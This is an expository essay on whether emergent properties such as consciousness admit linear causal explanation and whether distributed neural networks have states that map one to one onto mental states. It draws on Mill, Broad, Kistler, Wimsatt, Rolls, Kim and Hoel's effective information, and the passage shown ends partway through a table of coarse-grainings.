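# Emergent Properties, Linear Explanation and the Mapping Between Neural Networks and Mental States

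## The two claims and the terms they use

An emergent property is a property of a whole system that none of its parts has, although it depends on the parts and how they are arranged. The parts, their properties and their arrangement make up the emergent property's base. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* opens with the example of a tornado, which depends at every moment on the dust and debris that compose it, though a person can understand tornadoes rather well without knowing any particle physics. Many writers also consider consciousness emergent, with the brain's neurons as its base. Many of them think about the brain using artificial neural networks, in which large numbers of simple connected units work together.

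Two claims about such systems often appear together. The emergence claim is that no linear causal explanation can connect an emergent property, such as a conscious state, to its base. The mapping claim is that a network that spreads its information over many units has no states that match mental states, such as beliefs, one to one. In *On the Solvability of the Mind-Body Problem*, Jan Scheffel, a plasma physicist in Stockholm, uses the mathematics of nonlinear equations to argue for a version of the emergence claim. The mapping claim comes mainly from the philosophers Ramsey, Stich and Garon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, in 1991 they used small networks, one of them trained on sixteen propositions, to argue that a system can do simple cognitive tasks without containing anything that could correspond to a belief.

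Both claims matter to interpretability, the effort to explain what neural networks do in terms people understand. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, it is hard to work out how a trained network uses its units and connections because it responds to complicated cues whose importance shifts with context. Researchers would like to identify which part of the activity represents what the system takes to be true or what it is about to do. If the mapping claim holds, there may be no such part. The emergence claim, if true, means that a complete record of every unit could still leave the interesting property unexplained. How serious each limit is depends on what "match" and "linear" mean.

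### How a connectionist network works

A connectionist network is a system of simple units joined by connections. Today's neural networks are connectionist. Input units receive information from outside the network, output units deliver the result, and hidden units lie in between. Each unit has an activation, a number often between 0 and 1. Each connection has a weight, which is positive if the sending unit excites the receiving unit and negative if it inhibits it.

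The influence of unit *i* on unit *u* is the activation of *i* times the weight of the connection between them, so an activation of 1 and a weight of 0.02 give an influence of 0.02. The receiving unit adds up the influences it receives and applies an activation function to the total. With a step function whose threshold is 0.65, a total of 0.7 gives an activation of 1 and a total of 0.2 gives 0. Other networks use a smooth S-shaped curve instead. Since the units all apply much the same rule, a network's abilities depend mainly on its weights. Connecting each of a hundred input units to each of a hundred output units already takes 10,000 weights.

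A training program sets the weights automatically. In backpropagation, the most widely used method of training from examples, the weights start at random values. The program presents an input, compares the output with the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. It repeats this over many examples, often for hundreds of thousands of rounds.

After training, a network's weights stay fixed and hold what it has stored, while its activations change with each input. Philosophers of mind draw a similar distinction between standing and occurrent states. The belief that Paris is in France is a standing state, because someone who is fast asleep still has it. A toothache is occurrent, because it happens at a particular time. The weights are the natural place to look for anything like a standing belief, and the activation pattern (the list of all the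 unit activities at one moment) for anything like a current thought. The mapping claim can therefore be true of one kind of state and false of the other.

In a local representation, each unit stands for one thing. The standard example is the "grandmother neuron", which would fire when, and only when, its owner thinks of her grandmother. In a distributed representation, many units encode each item, and each unit helps to encode many items. Training tends to produce distributed representations. For example, NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg built in 1987 to turn English text into speech sounds, learned to distinguish consonants from vowels. It represented each category with a characteristic pattern of activity across all its hidden units, and had no single unit for either.

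Such patterns are easier to think about as points in a space with one dimension for each unit. Two units with activations 0.2 and 0.7 give one point on a plane, and a thousand units give one point in a thousand-dimensional space, where a computer can still measure distances. In Jeffrey Elman's networks of the early 1990s, which were trained to predict the next word of a sentence, nouns such as "boy" and "cat" were close together in this space and verbs such as "ate" were elsewhere. Networks that start from different random weights often divide the space in similar ways, even when their individual weights and unit activities are quite different. A researcher may therefore find a good match between two such networks by comparing regions of the space, even though a unit-by-unit comparison would show none. Much of the disagreement over the mapping claim is about whether to count a particular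 set of unit activities or a region of the space as a state.

### Supervenience and the kinds of mapping

The usual starting point for relating mental states to physical ones is supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) sums up the idea with the slogan "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". For example, if a forger copies an El Greco down to the last molecule of pigment, the copy must have the same colours and shapes as the original, because these supervene on the pigment. Price does not supervene on the pigment, since the copy will not sell for the same amount as the original.

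Supervenience is a weak relation that can hold in one direction only. Mental properties can supervene on physical ones even when physically different things are mentally the same, as a washing machine and a paper bag are because neither has a mind. Supervenience also doesn't explain anything, since it means only that two sets of properties vary together. Almost everyone accepts that the mental supervenes on the physical in some form, even dualists who think the mind is a separate substance. They disagree about whether a mental difference without a physical one is logically impossible or only ruled out by natural law. Both the emergence claim and the mapping claim are compatible with supervenience. Scheffel describes it as the idea that all processes have one-to-one physical counterparts, which is much stronger than the standard definition.

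Supervenience allows both one-to-one and many-to-one mappings from base states to higher-level states. Water and H2O are the textbook case of a one-to-one mapping, since all water is H2O and all H2O is water. Memory seems to be different, because humans have memories thanks to the hippocampus and bees thanks to structures called mushroom bodies. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses this example to introduce multiple realisation, in which several kinds of base state give the same higher-level state. Hilary Putnam made the point about pain and hunger in 1967, arguing that mammals, reptiles and molluscs are unlikely to share one kind of brain state whenever they are hungry. Multiple realisation is a many-to-one mapping from base states to mental states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* calls it "one-many" because it describes the mapping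 in the other direction, from the mental state to its bases.

Researchers disagree about how common multiple realisation is. In one famous example, experimenters rerouted ferrets' optic nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could see, apparently using their auditory cortex. But they saw much worse than ordinary ferrets, and their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy typical of visual cortex, so it is doubtful that the same ability had a different base.

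Supervenience rules out a one-to-many mapping, in which one base state goes with several different higher-level states. When such a mapping seems to appear, someone has probably defined the base too narrowly. For example, either of two painters could have produced the same arrangement of pigment, and it takes the history of the canvas to settle which one did. Elman's networks are a clearer example. They copy their hidden activity into a set of context units and feed it back in with the next word, so the same word can produce different patterns depending on what came before. The mapping from the word alone is one-to-many, but the word, context units and weights together determine a single pattern.

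For anyone trying to interpret a network, the direction of the mapping matters more than the fact that it isn't one-to-one. With a many-to-one mapping, someone who knows the full base and the rule can infer the higher-level state. They can't infer the base from the higher-level state alone, because more than one base can map to it.

### Three meanings of "linear"

The emergence claim depends on the word "linear", which has at least three uses. A relation is linear in the sense of additive when the joint effect of several causes equals the sum of their separate effects. A causal chain is linear when causes follow one another in order, at one scale and without feedback. A property has a linear readout when a weighted sum of unit activities recovers it. People who deny that an explanation is "linear" do not always say which sense they mean. Discussions of emergence have included failure of additivity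 since John Stuart Mill in 1843, and linearity is still one of the conditions that a merely aggregate property is supposed to meet.

The function XOR, short for "exclusive or", shows that inputs can completely determine an output that is not a weighted sum of them. It takes two inputs, *x* and *y*, each either 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Switching on either input alone raises the output by 1, so a weighted sum would give 2 when both are on, but XOR gives 0.

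Adding a threshold does not help. Suppose an output unit turns on when its weighted total exceeds a threshold. The threshold cannot be negative, because the unit must stay off when both inputs are 0. Each weight must exceed the threshold, because either input alone must turn the unit on. The sum of the two weights then exceeds it too, so the unit turns on when both inputs are 1, although it should stay off. Minsky and Papert analysed limits of this kind in 1969, and their book did a lot to reduce interest in neural networks for over a decade.

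The remedy is one hidden unit. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, drew a network whose hidden unit, here called *h*, comes on only when both inputs are on. Its threshold is 1.5, and each input reaches it through a weight of 1. The output unit receives *x* and *y* with weights of 1 and *h* with a weight of −2:

| *x* | *y* | *h* = *x* AND *y* | *x* + *y* − 2*h* |
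|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

XOR now has a linear readout from *x*, *y* and *h*, though it has none from *x* and *y* alone. The nonlinearity is in the step that computes *h*. As Rumelhart and colleagues note, *h* is just another input to the output unit. The network is also a causal chain, with signals running only forward from input to hidden unit to output. So a small system with nothing mysterious about it can be linear as a chain, non-additive in its inputs, and linearly readable once *h* is included.

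The reverse combination is just as easy to build. An example is a unit whose next value is a constant plus a fixed multiple of its present value, *x*ₙ₊₁ = *A* + λ*x*ₙ. The unit feeds back on itself at every step, so it is not a causal chain in the strict sense, but the contributions add.

Scheffel uses that equation as his example of a process that has an explanation, because a short formula gives the value after any number of steps. He contrasts it with the logistic equation, *x*ₙ₊₁ = λ*x*ₙ(1 − *x*ₙ), which has no such formula for nearly all values of λ, so the thousandth value can only be found by calculating all the values before it. Because neurons interact nonlinearly and in enormous numbers, he concludes that no theory simpler than the brain itself will explain consciousness in terms of neurons. The mathematical contrast is sound, but the conclusion also requires the premise that an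 explanation must be a compact formula for the outcome. That premise is demanding, since even the logistic equation, a complete and very short account of how each value produces the next, would not count as an explanation.

In *Can Neurobiology Teach us Anything about Consciousness?*, the philosopher Patricia Churchland (1995) draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact about neurons. She writes that because neurons behave nonlinearly, the properties of a network are never a simple "sum of the parts". They are still some complicated function of the parts, and she sees finding that function as ordinary, slow experimental work. Her position shows that someone can accept non-additivity and still hope for an explanation.

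### Why the claims are independent

One of the two claims can be true without the other, because a system can be nonlinear without its states being hard to match with anything, as temperature shows. In a gas, the average kinetic energy of a molecule's motion is half its mass times the average of its squared speed, and this energy is proportional to the absolute temperature. UCF Pressbooks' *Kinetic Theory* derives this relationship from the collisions of molecules with the walls of a box.

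A gas of two equal atoms is too small to have a real temperature, but it is enough to show the arithmetic. In units where an atom's energy is its speed squared, atoms with speeds 1 and 7 have energies 1 and 49, with a mean of 25. Two atoms that both have speed 5 also have a mean energy of 25. Different bases give the same higher-level value, so the mapping is many-to-one. It is still additive, because the mean is half of one energy plus half of the other.

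The same gas is no longer additive when it is described in speeds. A push that takes a resting atom to speed 1 gives it an energy of 1. Two such pushes take it to speed 2 and an energy of 4, twice the sum of their separate effects. Only the choice of variables has changed, so calling a relation linear or nonlinear means little without specifying the variables.

Cubing a number is the opposite case, a mapping that is one-to-one but not linear. No two numbers have the same cube, but the cube of 1 + 1 is 8, while the two separate cubes add up to 2. Showing that neurons interact nonlinearly therefore doesn't show that mental states lack matching patterns of activity. Nor does finding many brain patterns behind one mental state rule out a linear relation between them.

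The remaining term is "causal". Churchland insists that temperature is the mean kinetic energy of molecules, not an effect of their motion, and she expects conscious states to turn out to be brain activity in the same way. Woodward, a philosopher who defends emergence, proposes instead that the base causes what emerges from it, and that an emergent property can have an explanation, though not one of the familiar scientific kind. If Churchland is right, the emergence claim could be trivially true, because there would be only one thing to explain and so no causal explanation of any sort, linear or otherwise.

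## Does the base cause its emergent properties, and is the relation linear?

### Effects that add up and effects that do not

In the chapter *Of the Composition of Causes* in *A System of Logic*, Mill starts with a body that two forces push at once, one north and one east. The body ends up exactly where it would have been if the forces had acted one after the other. Mill called all additive cases like this one the Composition of Causes, and he included subtraction. If a stream fills a reservoir as fast as a drain empties it, the level stays the same, but the stream and the drain have each had their full effect.

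Mill thought chemistry worked differently. Water shows no trace of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen. Heat can break the rule too. A certain amount might make a body expand, twice as much might melt it, and three times as much might decompose it, but there is no ratio between expanding and melting. Mill called the laws that apply in such cases heteropathic, and he thought many of them governed living bodies. In 1875 Lewes named the two kinds of effect "resultant" and "emergent", and the philosophical term "emergent" comes from him.

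Mill also drew a conclusion about explanation, which is an early form of the emergence claim:

1. People can deduce what several causes will do together from what each does alone only if the effects add up.
2. In chemistry and in living things, the effects often do not add up.
3. So nobody can deduce the laws of chemistry and life from the laws of the ingredients.

The first premise is the weak point. Kistler (2025), in *The Material Mind*, objects that people have to learn from experience even that effects add up. Nobody could know before trying it that two one-kilogram bags of flour will weigh two kilograms together. Any prediction about a combination needs a law for how the parts combine, and a non-additive law will do as well as an additive one. Mill came close to admitting this. He hoped chemists would find "laws of the generation of laws", and saw Dalton's law of definite proportions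 as a partial example. His argument therefore supports only the conclusion that knowing how the parts behave in isolation is not enough to predict how they will behave together.

Even Mill's standard example of addition is slightly wrong. He wrote that a compound always weighs precisely as much as its elements combined, but Kistler points out that a solid object has a little less mass than its atoms would have separately, because bonding lowers their energy.

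### Broad's laws between levels

In *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, a chapter of *The Mind and its Place in Nature* (1925), Broad described a world without emergence. It would have one kind of stuff, which could change only in position. A single law would determine how any two particles affect each other, and a single rule would combine these effects for larger groups. Newtonian gravity comes very close to this, since the pull of many particles on one is the vector sum of the pulls they would exert separately. Broad granted that such unity has a strong aesthetic appeal.

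Broad argued that it could not be the whole truth. Even if the particles do behave in this way, there must still be laws by which a region containing certain particles, moving in certain ways, has a particular shade of red or a temperature of 57°C. He called these laws trans-physical and thought they could not reduce to laws of motion, because colour and temperature are different characteristics from shape and motion.

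In the example of temperature, Broad was thinking of heat as a quality that people perceive in things. He knew the molecular theory of heat, which lets physicists derive temperature from the motion of molecules, and was willing to accept it as far as it went. His argument therefore depends on the premise that perceived qualities are irreducibly different from arrangements of particles, which a reductionist denies. The argument does not depend on addition. Even if a trans-physical law made redness increase linearly with some quantity in the base, Broad would still have regarded the law as a brute fact.

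Broad considered a similar view of chemical compounds. On that view, the silver, the chlorine and their arrangement completely determine the properties of silver chloride. Yet a "mathematical archangel" who could see atoms could not predict those properties without having observed samples of the compound, because the law linking it to its components would apply only to that compound and would not follow from anything more general.

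Quantum mechanics arrived at about the same time and counted heavily against this view of chemistry. Kistler works through the simplest case, the hydrogen molecular ion, in which two protons share one electron. A formula called the Hamiltonian describes the energy of the system:

H = p²/2m − e²/r₁ − e²/r₂ + e²/R

Here *p* is the electron's momentum, *m* is its mass, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are its distances from the two protons, *R* is the distance between the protons, and *e* is the charge. The formula contains the electron's energy of motion, its attraction to each proton, and the repulsion between the protons. Physicists put the formula into Schrödinger's equation and calculate the lowest possible energy for each value of *R*. This energy is smallest at one distance. Moving the protons closer together or further apart from there takes energy, so the molecule is stable. The calculation uses laws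 that also apply to many other systems.

A property that is emergent in Broad's sense can therefore stop being emergent when someone derives the law behind it. Kistler concludes that this kind of emergence only reflects the state of science at a given time, and expects scientists will probably reduce the remaining cases too. For conscious states, this is an uncertain induction. The successes in chemistry support it only to the extent that the step from neurons to experience resembles the step from atoms to molecules, and Broad's remarks about red are a reason to doubt that it does.

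### Tests for a mere aggregate

If emergent properties can have explanations, something else must set them apart. Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, proposed that it is organisation. He reports that most scientists regard a property of a system as emergent if it depends on how the parts are organised, and he sees no conflict between this and reduction. His method was to define the opposite case, a mere aggregate, and then look for ways in which properties fail to be one. The mass of a heap of stones is the standard aggregate. Kistler illustrates Wimsatt's four conditions with examples of properties that do not meet them:

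| Condition | What a mere aggregate does | A property that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Parts swap places | It stays the same | What a stretch of DNA does, since a gene's expression depends on its position after a control sequence |
| The system gains or loses a part | It changes in amount but not in kind | The stability of an arch, which is lost when one stone is missing |
| The parts are rearranged in space | It stays the same | A gene's ability to produce a trait, which recombination can alter |
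| Parts interact | It does not depend on the interaction | Haemoglobin's ability to take up oxygen, which interaction among its four subunits makes easier |

The last condition involves linearity, because parts that help or hinder each other do not make separate contributions that can be added.

For Wimsatt, failing any one of these conditions is enough to make a property emergent. Kistler argues that the first three do not capture every case. A quartz crystal is transparent and has a characteristic shape, although none of its molecules is transparent or has that shape. Yet the crystal keeps both properties if some of its molecules change places or go missing. Interaction is present in every case of emergence but is not enough on its own. The stones in a heap attract each other by gravity, but nobody thinks this makes the heap's mass emergent.

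In a later paper, Wimsatt cautions that the conditions may overlap and that addition is not always the right standard, since multiplication or another operation is more suitable in some contexts. He also warns that scientists often make a system look aggregative by using approximations. An additive model can fit a non-additive system well within a narrow range, just as a short enough piece of almost any smooth curve looks straight.

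### Non-additivity as a mark of emergence

Kistler draws on Mill to specify which interactions matter. He proposes that a property of a whole is emergent if none of the parts has it and the law used to derive it from the parts is non-linear. Mill's distinction was about causes, but Kistler applies it to composition. He also drops Mill's conclusion about explanation, because he holds that emergent and resultant properties are equally explainable and differ only in the form of the law. The stability of the hydrogen ion counts as emergent because the ion's Hamiltonian is not the sum of the Hamiltonians its parts would have separately.

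That verdict depends on what is being added. The formula for the ion is a sum, with one term for the electron's motion and one for each pair of particles. It is additive over pairs but not over single particles, because the attraction between an electron and a proton does not belong to either of them alone. Broad's ideal of mechanism required only a simple rule for combining pairs. The same molecule can therefore be a case of emergence by Kistler's criterion and nearly a model case of mechanism by Broad's.

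Kistler finds that non-linearity is not sufficient for emergence. According to the Weber–Fechner law, the strength of a sensation is *S* = *k* log *I*, where *I* is the strength of the stimulus and *k* is a constant. Doubling the light from a lamp always adds the same amount, *k* log 2, to the sensation. The law is non-linear, but a stronger stimulus produces only a stronger sensation of the same kind. Mass causes a similar difficulty. Since a solid has slightly less mass than its atoms have in total when separate, Kistler accepts that its mass is emergent by this criterion. Yet he uses a person's weight of 70 kg as his standard example of a property that is not emergent in any interesting sense.

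He therefore adds a condition from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies which features of a shape survive stretching and bending. Pure wavelengths of visible light form a line, from about 400 to 700 nanometres. The colours people see form a rough circle when arranged by similarity. Violet and red are at opposite ends of the line, but people find them no more different than yellow and green. Stretching and bending can't turn a line into a circle without joining its ends, so the space of experienced colours has a new structure.

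This condition separates colour from brightness, but it gives no reason to think that colour cannot be explained. Kistler himself describes part of the mechanism. The eye has three types of cone, which respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths. One channel in the visual system adds the long and medium signals and encodes light and dark. Another subtracts the medium signal from the long one and encodes red and green. A third subtracts the short signal from the sum of the other two and encodes yellow and blue. On this description, each channel is a linear readout of the cone signals. An important step in the relation between wavelength and experienced colour is therefore linear, although the relation as a whole is not.

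An account of this kind explains why colours resemble and oppose each other as they do, but not why there is any experience at all. Kistler responds that explanation always ends in laws that could conceivably have been different, and that the laws leading to experience are no more mysterious in principle than the laws of chemistry. This will not satisfy someone who shares Broad's intuition about red, but their objection is no longer about linearity.

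### Does the base cause the emergent property?

So far the question has been about the form of the relation between an emergent property and its base. Kistler also denies that the relation is causal:

1. A cause and its effect are separate events that do not overlap in space and time.
2. An emergent property exists at the same time as its base, and the parts that have the base properties lie inside the whole that has the emergent one.
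3. So the base does not cause the emergent property.

Instead, he says, the base determines the property through a non-causal law of composition. A metal conducts electricity because of how its electrons behave, but there is no delay between that behavior and the conductivity. By contrast, the formation of a molecule is an ordinary causal process in which two atoms approach each other over time until they bond.

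Kistler argues here mainly against the philosopher John Searle, who held that processes in the brain cause mental states and called consciousness a "causally emergent" property. Searle compared the mind to a piston, whose solidity depends on its molecules but still has effects of its own. Kistler accepts that the parts of the brain act causally on each other and that their interactions determine the mental state, but he argues that Searle is not justified in concluding that the interactions cause it.

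He makes the same criticism of E. J. Lowe's comparison of consciousness to a spider's web. The spider produces the web, which then has "a life of its own", a phrase Lowe took from Searle. But spinning a web is a causal process that takes time, and the finished web can survive the spider. A mental state ends as soon as the brain activity under it ends, so the web is a poor model of how a mind depends on a brain.

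The argument depends on its first premise, and Kistler acknowledges that the nature of causation is controversial. In *A Neuroscience Levels of Explanation Approach to the Mind and the Brain*, the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls (2021) reaches a similar conclusion from the way computers and brains work. He argues that causes operate within a level of description but not between levels. When a program adds *a* to *b*, for example, logic gates in the processor change state. The addition and the switching happen at the same time and are one process described at two levels.

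Events within a level, by contrast, are separated by measurable delays. When a monkey sees a face, neurons in its primary visual cortex may start firing after 30 to 40 milliseconds. Neurons further along, which respond selectively to faces, start after about 90 to 100 milliseconds. Rolls says that activity in the earlier areas causes activity in the later ones. But the monkey recognizes the face at the same time as the later neurons are active as a population, so he does not call one the cause of the other.

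Rolls (2021), in *Mind Causality*, turns this into three requirements. Intervening on a cause must change the effect, the cause must come first, and both must be at the same level. The last requirement comes close to assuming what he wants to show. He adds it because mental events always come with brain events, so a test by intervention alone could not rule out causes between levels. Timing gives him more independent support, as does an example from computer models of memory. In a network where each neuron has 12,000 connections to others and 2 per cent of the neurons are active in each memory, the theory gives a capacity of about 36,000 memories. If researchers store too many, recall breaks down. The simulation contains no instruction to check the number of memories against the capacity law. Each neuron only responds to the others, so the limit is a result of their interactions and the law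 does not make the neurons fail.

In *Explaining the Ontological Emergence of Consciousness*, Woodward defends the causal reading. He suggests that the basic particles of a brain have a power that they can exercise only together. When several people lift a car, each lifts part of its weight, but when several people found a club, nobody founds part of it, because the power to form a club is essentially collective. Woodward thinks that particles generate consciousness in the way that people found a club. His contrast is a new version of Mill's, since only the lifters' individual contributions add up to the total effect.

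Woodward has to explain how this would work. The founders of a club coordinate by sharing an intention, which particles cannot do, and he speculates that quantum entanglement plays this role in the brain. He also proposes that a system is conscious only if it contains parts that can push its behaviour in conflicting directions, as when someone carrying a hot plate has an urge to drop it but also wants to get the food to the table. He doesn't know how many such parts it takes. Because of multiple realisation, he concludes that the particles' powers do not determine which experience occurs. In his view, the conscious subject determines this, as a new individual that responds to the state of the brain as a whole. His causal reading thus requires several further claims, many of which he supports only by argument and conjecture.

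Woodward says that the particles generate experience synchronously, so he has to reject Kistler's first premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the causal reading, due to O'Connor and Wong, that can keep this premise because the base at one time causes the emergent property at a later time. Kistler's and Rolls's arguments don't apply to this version, because both assume that the base and the emergent property exist at the same time. Their account implies some delay, however short, between brain activity and the experience it produces. If there is no such delay, a law of composition is the right kind of explanation to look for, and the lack of a causal explanation is not a shortcoming.

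### Do emergent properties cause anything?

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised a different problem, about what an emergent property can do once it exists. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, his argument has five premises:

1. An emergent property occurs only with a base that guarantees it at that moment.
2. Emergent properties are real.
3. Emergent properties have effects.
4. An emergent property is distinct from its base.
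5. Every physical effect has a purely physical cause.

Suppose that thirst makes a woman reach for a glass. The movement is physical, so by the fifth premise it has a physical cause, presumably the brain state on which the thirst depends. If the thirst is distinct from that state, the movement has two causes, each sufficient on its own, as when two people happen to hit a target with stones at the same instant. Saying that thirst causes only other mental states, such as an intention to drink, does not help, because the brain state underlying the thirst causes the brain state underlying the intention and so brings about the intention as well.

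Coincidences with stones are rare, but these premises imply that every effect of an emergent property involves one. Kim found that implausible and gave up the fourth premise, concluding that the thirst is the brain state. Other philosophers give up the third and accept that experiences have no effects. Many defenders of stronger forms of emergence give up the fifth, which commits them to fundamental powers that appear only in complex systems. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin wrote in 1992 that there was "not a scintilla of evidence" for such powers.

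One strong reply keeps all five premises. Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, understands emergence as material dependence at a given time combined with some independence, including causal independence. This sounds like the combination that Kim attacked. Wilson's solution is that an emergent property has only some of its base's causal powers. The woman's exact brain state can make her reach for the glass and can also produce a particular pattern on a scanner. Her thirst has only the first power. When she reaches, the thirst and the brain state share one exercise of one power, so they do not compete. They are still distinct because the brain state has further powers.

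The reply also explains why people mention thirst at all. If a few of her neurons had fired differently, the woman would still have been thirsty and would still have reached for the glass. Saying that she was thirsty leaves out the details of her brain state that made no difference. Some researchers try to measure, in bits, how much a coarser description gains by omitting such details.

Wilson's reply removes the coincidence, but it leaves thirst unable to do anything that the brain state could not do. A critic may say that there are only brain states, and that "thirst" is a convenient word for a large group of them. The reply does not refute this critic, who objects to counting thirst as something extra but not to using it in explanations. Both sides can agree that the coarser description is sometimes the better explanation, and that may be enough for someone who wants to know why a brain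 or a network behaved as it did.

### Simple chains and mechanisms

A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a system and shows how their interactions produce what the system does. Hölken (2024), in *Mechanistic Explanations in the Cognitive Sciences*, argues that such explanations usually treat causes as a chain and therefore fail for brains. His model of a chain is a light switch. Someone flicks the switch, the circuit closes, current reaches the bulb, and the bulb lights up. Hölken finds three assumptions in this story:

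- **Fixed structure.** The connections between the parts, and the range of states each part can be in, stay the same throughout.
- **Causes before effects.** Causation runs forwards along the chain, and an effect never influences the cause that preceded it.
- **One scale.** Things cause changes only in other things of roughly the same size and speed. If a solar cell powers the bulb, its absorption of light is part of what the power supply does and not a cause of it.

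Hölken says that linear explanation does not fit brains. Synapses rewire, which changes the brain's structure, and processes run at the same time on scales from a single neuron to rhythms across the whole cortex. He also cites an experiment in which switching off some neurons shifted a monkey's eye movements instead of abolishing them. A wolf pack has similar features. When prey becomes scarce, individual wolves change their behaviour until the whole pack hunts differently, which then affects each wolf. No wolf has a narrowly defined job like that of a switch. Hölken prefers to explain such systems with a landscape of possible states, in which the system tends to fall into valleys and avoid hills.

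His examples put only two of the three assumptions in dispute, fixed structure and the single scale. None of the examples involves an effect that influences its own earlier cause. Feedback doesn't either, because a neuron's output can return only as an input to its later activity.

Changing structure rules out a simple chain, but a mechanism can include the change. Rolls, for example, explains how the hippocampus recalls a whole memory from a fragment. During an event, synapses grow stronger between neurons that are active together. Later a cue, such as the place where someone met a friend, activates some of those neurons. They excite the others through the strengthened synapses until the full pattern returns, including the friend. In the rat, about 300,000 neurons can store roughly 10,000 memories this way. Each memory is a valley in the kind of landscape that Hölken recommends, and no single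 neuron is responsible for it. Yet the mechanism explains the landscape entirely through neurons, their connections and a rule for how the connections change.

The assumption of a single scale is harder to judge, because Hölken and Rolls disagree about whether a whole can act on its parts. Rolls considers the claim that the environment acts "downwards" on genes, for example when hot weather switches on genes for sweating. He answers that every step is biological, since the body warms up and certain genes respond to its temperature. A similar answer could apply to the wolves, since each wolf reacts to those around it. Hölken would reply that a pack changes more slowly than its members, so there is no common timescale on which the members simply make up the pack. That is a good reason to study both timescales, but it does not show that the pack exerts an influence beyond what the wolves do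 to each other.

Hölken's argument is therefore effective against chains of parts with fixed, separate jobs, but much less so against mechanisms in general. He allows that mechanisms may be the best answer to general questions, such as how neurons produce trains of spikes from their membrane voltage, and he leaves open whether the two styles of explanation can be combined. His more lasting point is that, to explain why one neuron responded as it did on a particular occasion, a researcher may need to know what the rest of the network was doing at the time.

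### Following an image network layer by layer

The simplest kind of trained image network satisfies Hölken's three assumptions. Its weights are fixed, its signals run forwards from layer to layer, and its units all operate on the same scale. It is still far from additive, because its units respond non-linearly. In the Brains Blog's *Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys used such networks as a test case for what he calls conceptual emergence, which occurs when people need a new way of representing something to understand it.

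Image networks looked like good candidates for emergence. Each layer depends on the one before it but has its own representation, and at first nobody could interpret the inner layers. Humphreys compares them to the raw data of a CT scanner, which most people cannot interpret until a mathematical transformation turns it into a picture. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus found a similar method for networks, which maps a layer's activity back to the pixels of an image. The first layer represented edges, the next represented combinations of edges, and further layers continued in this way until the network classified the image. Humphreys thinks that seeing how each stage is composed from the one before undermines the original impression of emergence.

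He had two reservations. The readable pictures might be partly an artefact of the method that produces them. Hiding part of an object could also make a network fail suddenly, while people cope well with partly hidden objects. The network's way of building up an image might therefore be less stable than the way language builds up meanings. He added that such a failure would not by itself prove emergence.

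His example removes the mystery, but whether it also removes the emergence depends on how emergence is defined. By Wimsatt's tests, the network's ability to recognise a cat is still emergent, since no single unit can do it and scrambling the connections would destroy it. The example is also a favourable case because signals pass through each layer only once. In a network with feedback, the same units take part repeatedly, so a researcher has to follow their activity over time as well as from layer to layer.

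## Formal measures of how states at one scale map to states at another

### Multiple realisation and the choice of grain

Putnam's argument about hunger in different animals persuaded many philosophers that mental states and brain states do not match one to one. In 1974 Jerry Fodor extended the argument to the sciences in general. Economists have laws about payments, but people can pay with banknotes, cheques or strings of shell beads, which have nothing interesting in common physically. Translating an economic law into physics would require an open-ended list of the physical forms a payment can take. Fodor thought psychology was related to neuroscience in much the same way.

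William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale replied in 1999 that such arguments usually compare a coarse description of minds with a fine description of brains. Anyone who calls both a human and an octopus hungry is ignoring large differences in what they eat, how they look for it and how else hunger affects their behaviour. If the same person then treats every anatomical difference as a different brain state, the mapping will be many-to-one. But neuroscientists normally identify corresponding areas in the brains of different people, and even of different species, although no two brains are exactly alike. When minds and brains are described in equal detail, many of the familiar examples look much closer to one-to-one.

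The reply shows that the kind of mapping depends on the grain of the descriptions, but it also makes one-to-one mappings fairly easy to produce. Suppose a brain has four states, A, B, C and D, and its owner is hungry in the first three. If A, B and C are put into one group, that group corresponds to hunger and D corresponds to its absence. Any states can be grouped this way, however unrelated they are, and Fodor could answer that the group is still only a list. A one-to-one mapping is informative only if there is some further reason to group those particular states.

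Researchers call this kind of grouping coarse-graining. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways and eight in 4,140 (Jansma and Hoel, 2025, *Engineering Emergence*). One way to choose among these groupings is by how well they predict. *What is emergence, after all?* (2025) defines emergence as a many-to-one mapping in which the coarse description still predicts what will happen, even though it leaves out most of the detail. This is why engineers can design bridges without quantum field theory.

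### Effective information

Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, proposed comparing groupings by their effective information. This is the amount of information, in bits, that a system's present state gives about its next state when a researcher sets the system to each possible state equally often. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

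Suppose that states A, B and C move at random among themselves, so that each leads to A, B or C with probability 1/3, while D always stays at D. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The researcher sets the system to each state a quarter of the time. The next state is then equally likely to be any of the four, which is an uncertainty of log₂ 4 = 2 bits.
2. Learning that the setting was D removes all of this uncertainty, so it provides 2 bits.
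3. Learning that the setting was A leaves three equally likely outcomes, an uncertainty of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. It therefore provides only 0.415 bits, and so does learning that the setting was B or C.
4. The average is (3 × 0.415 + 2) ÷ 4, or about 0.81 bits.

Combining A, B and C into a single state, X, gives a system with two states, each of which always leads to itself. If the researcher sets the system to X half the time and to D half the time, the next state is uncertain by 1 bit. Knowing the setting removes all of that uncertainty, so the effective information rises to 1 bit. Hoel and his colleagues call such a rise causal emergence.

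Most groupings do worse. To set the system to a group, the researcher sets it to each member of the group equally often, which gives these results:

| Grouping | Effective information |
|---|---|
| A, B, C and D all separate | 0.81 bits |
| A with B; C and D separate | 0.92 bits |
| A with B and C; D separate | 1 bit |
| A with B; C with D | 0.08 bits |
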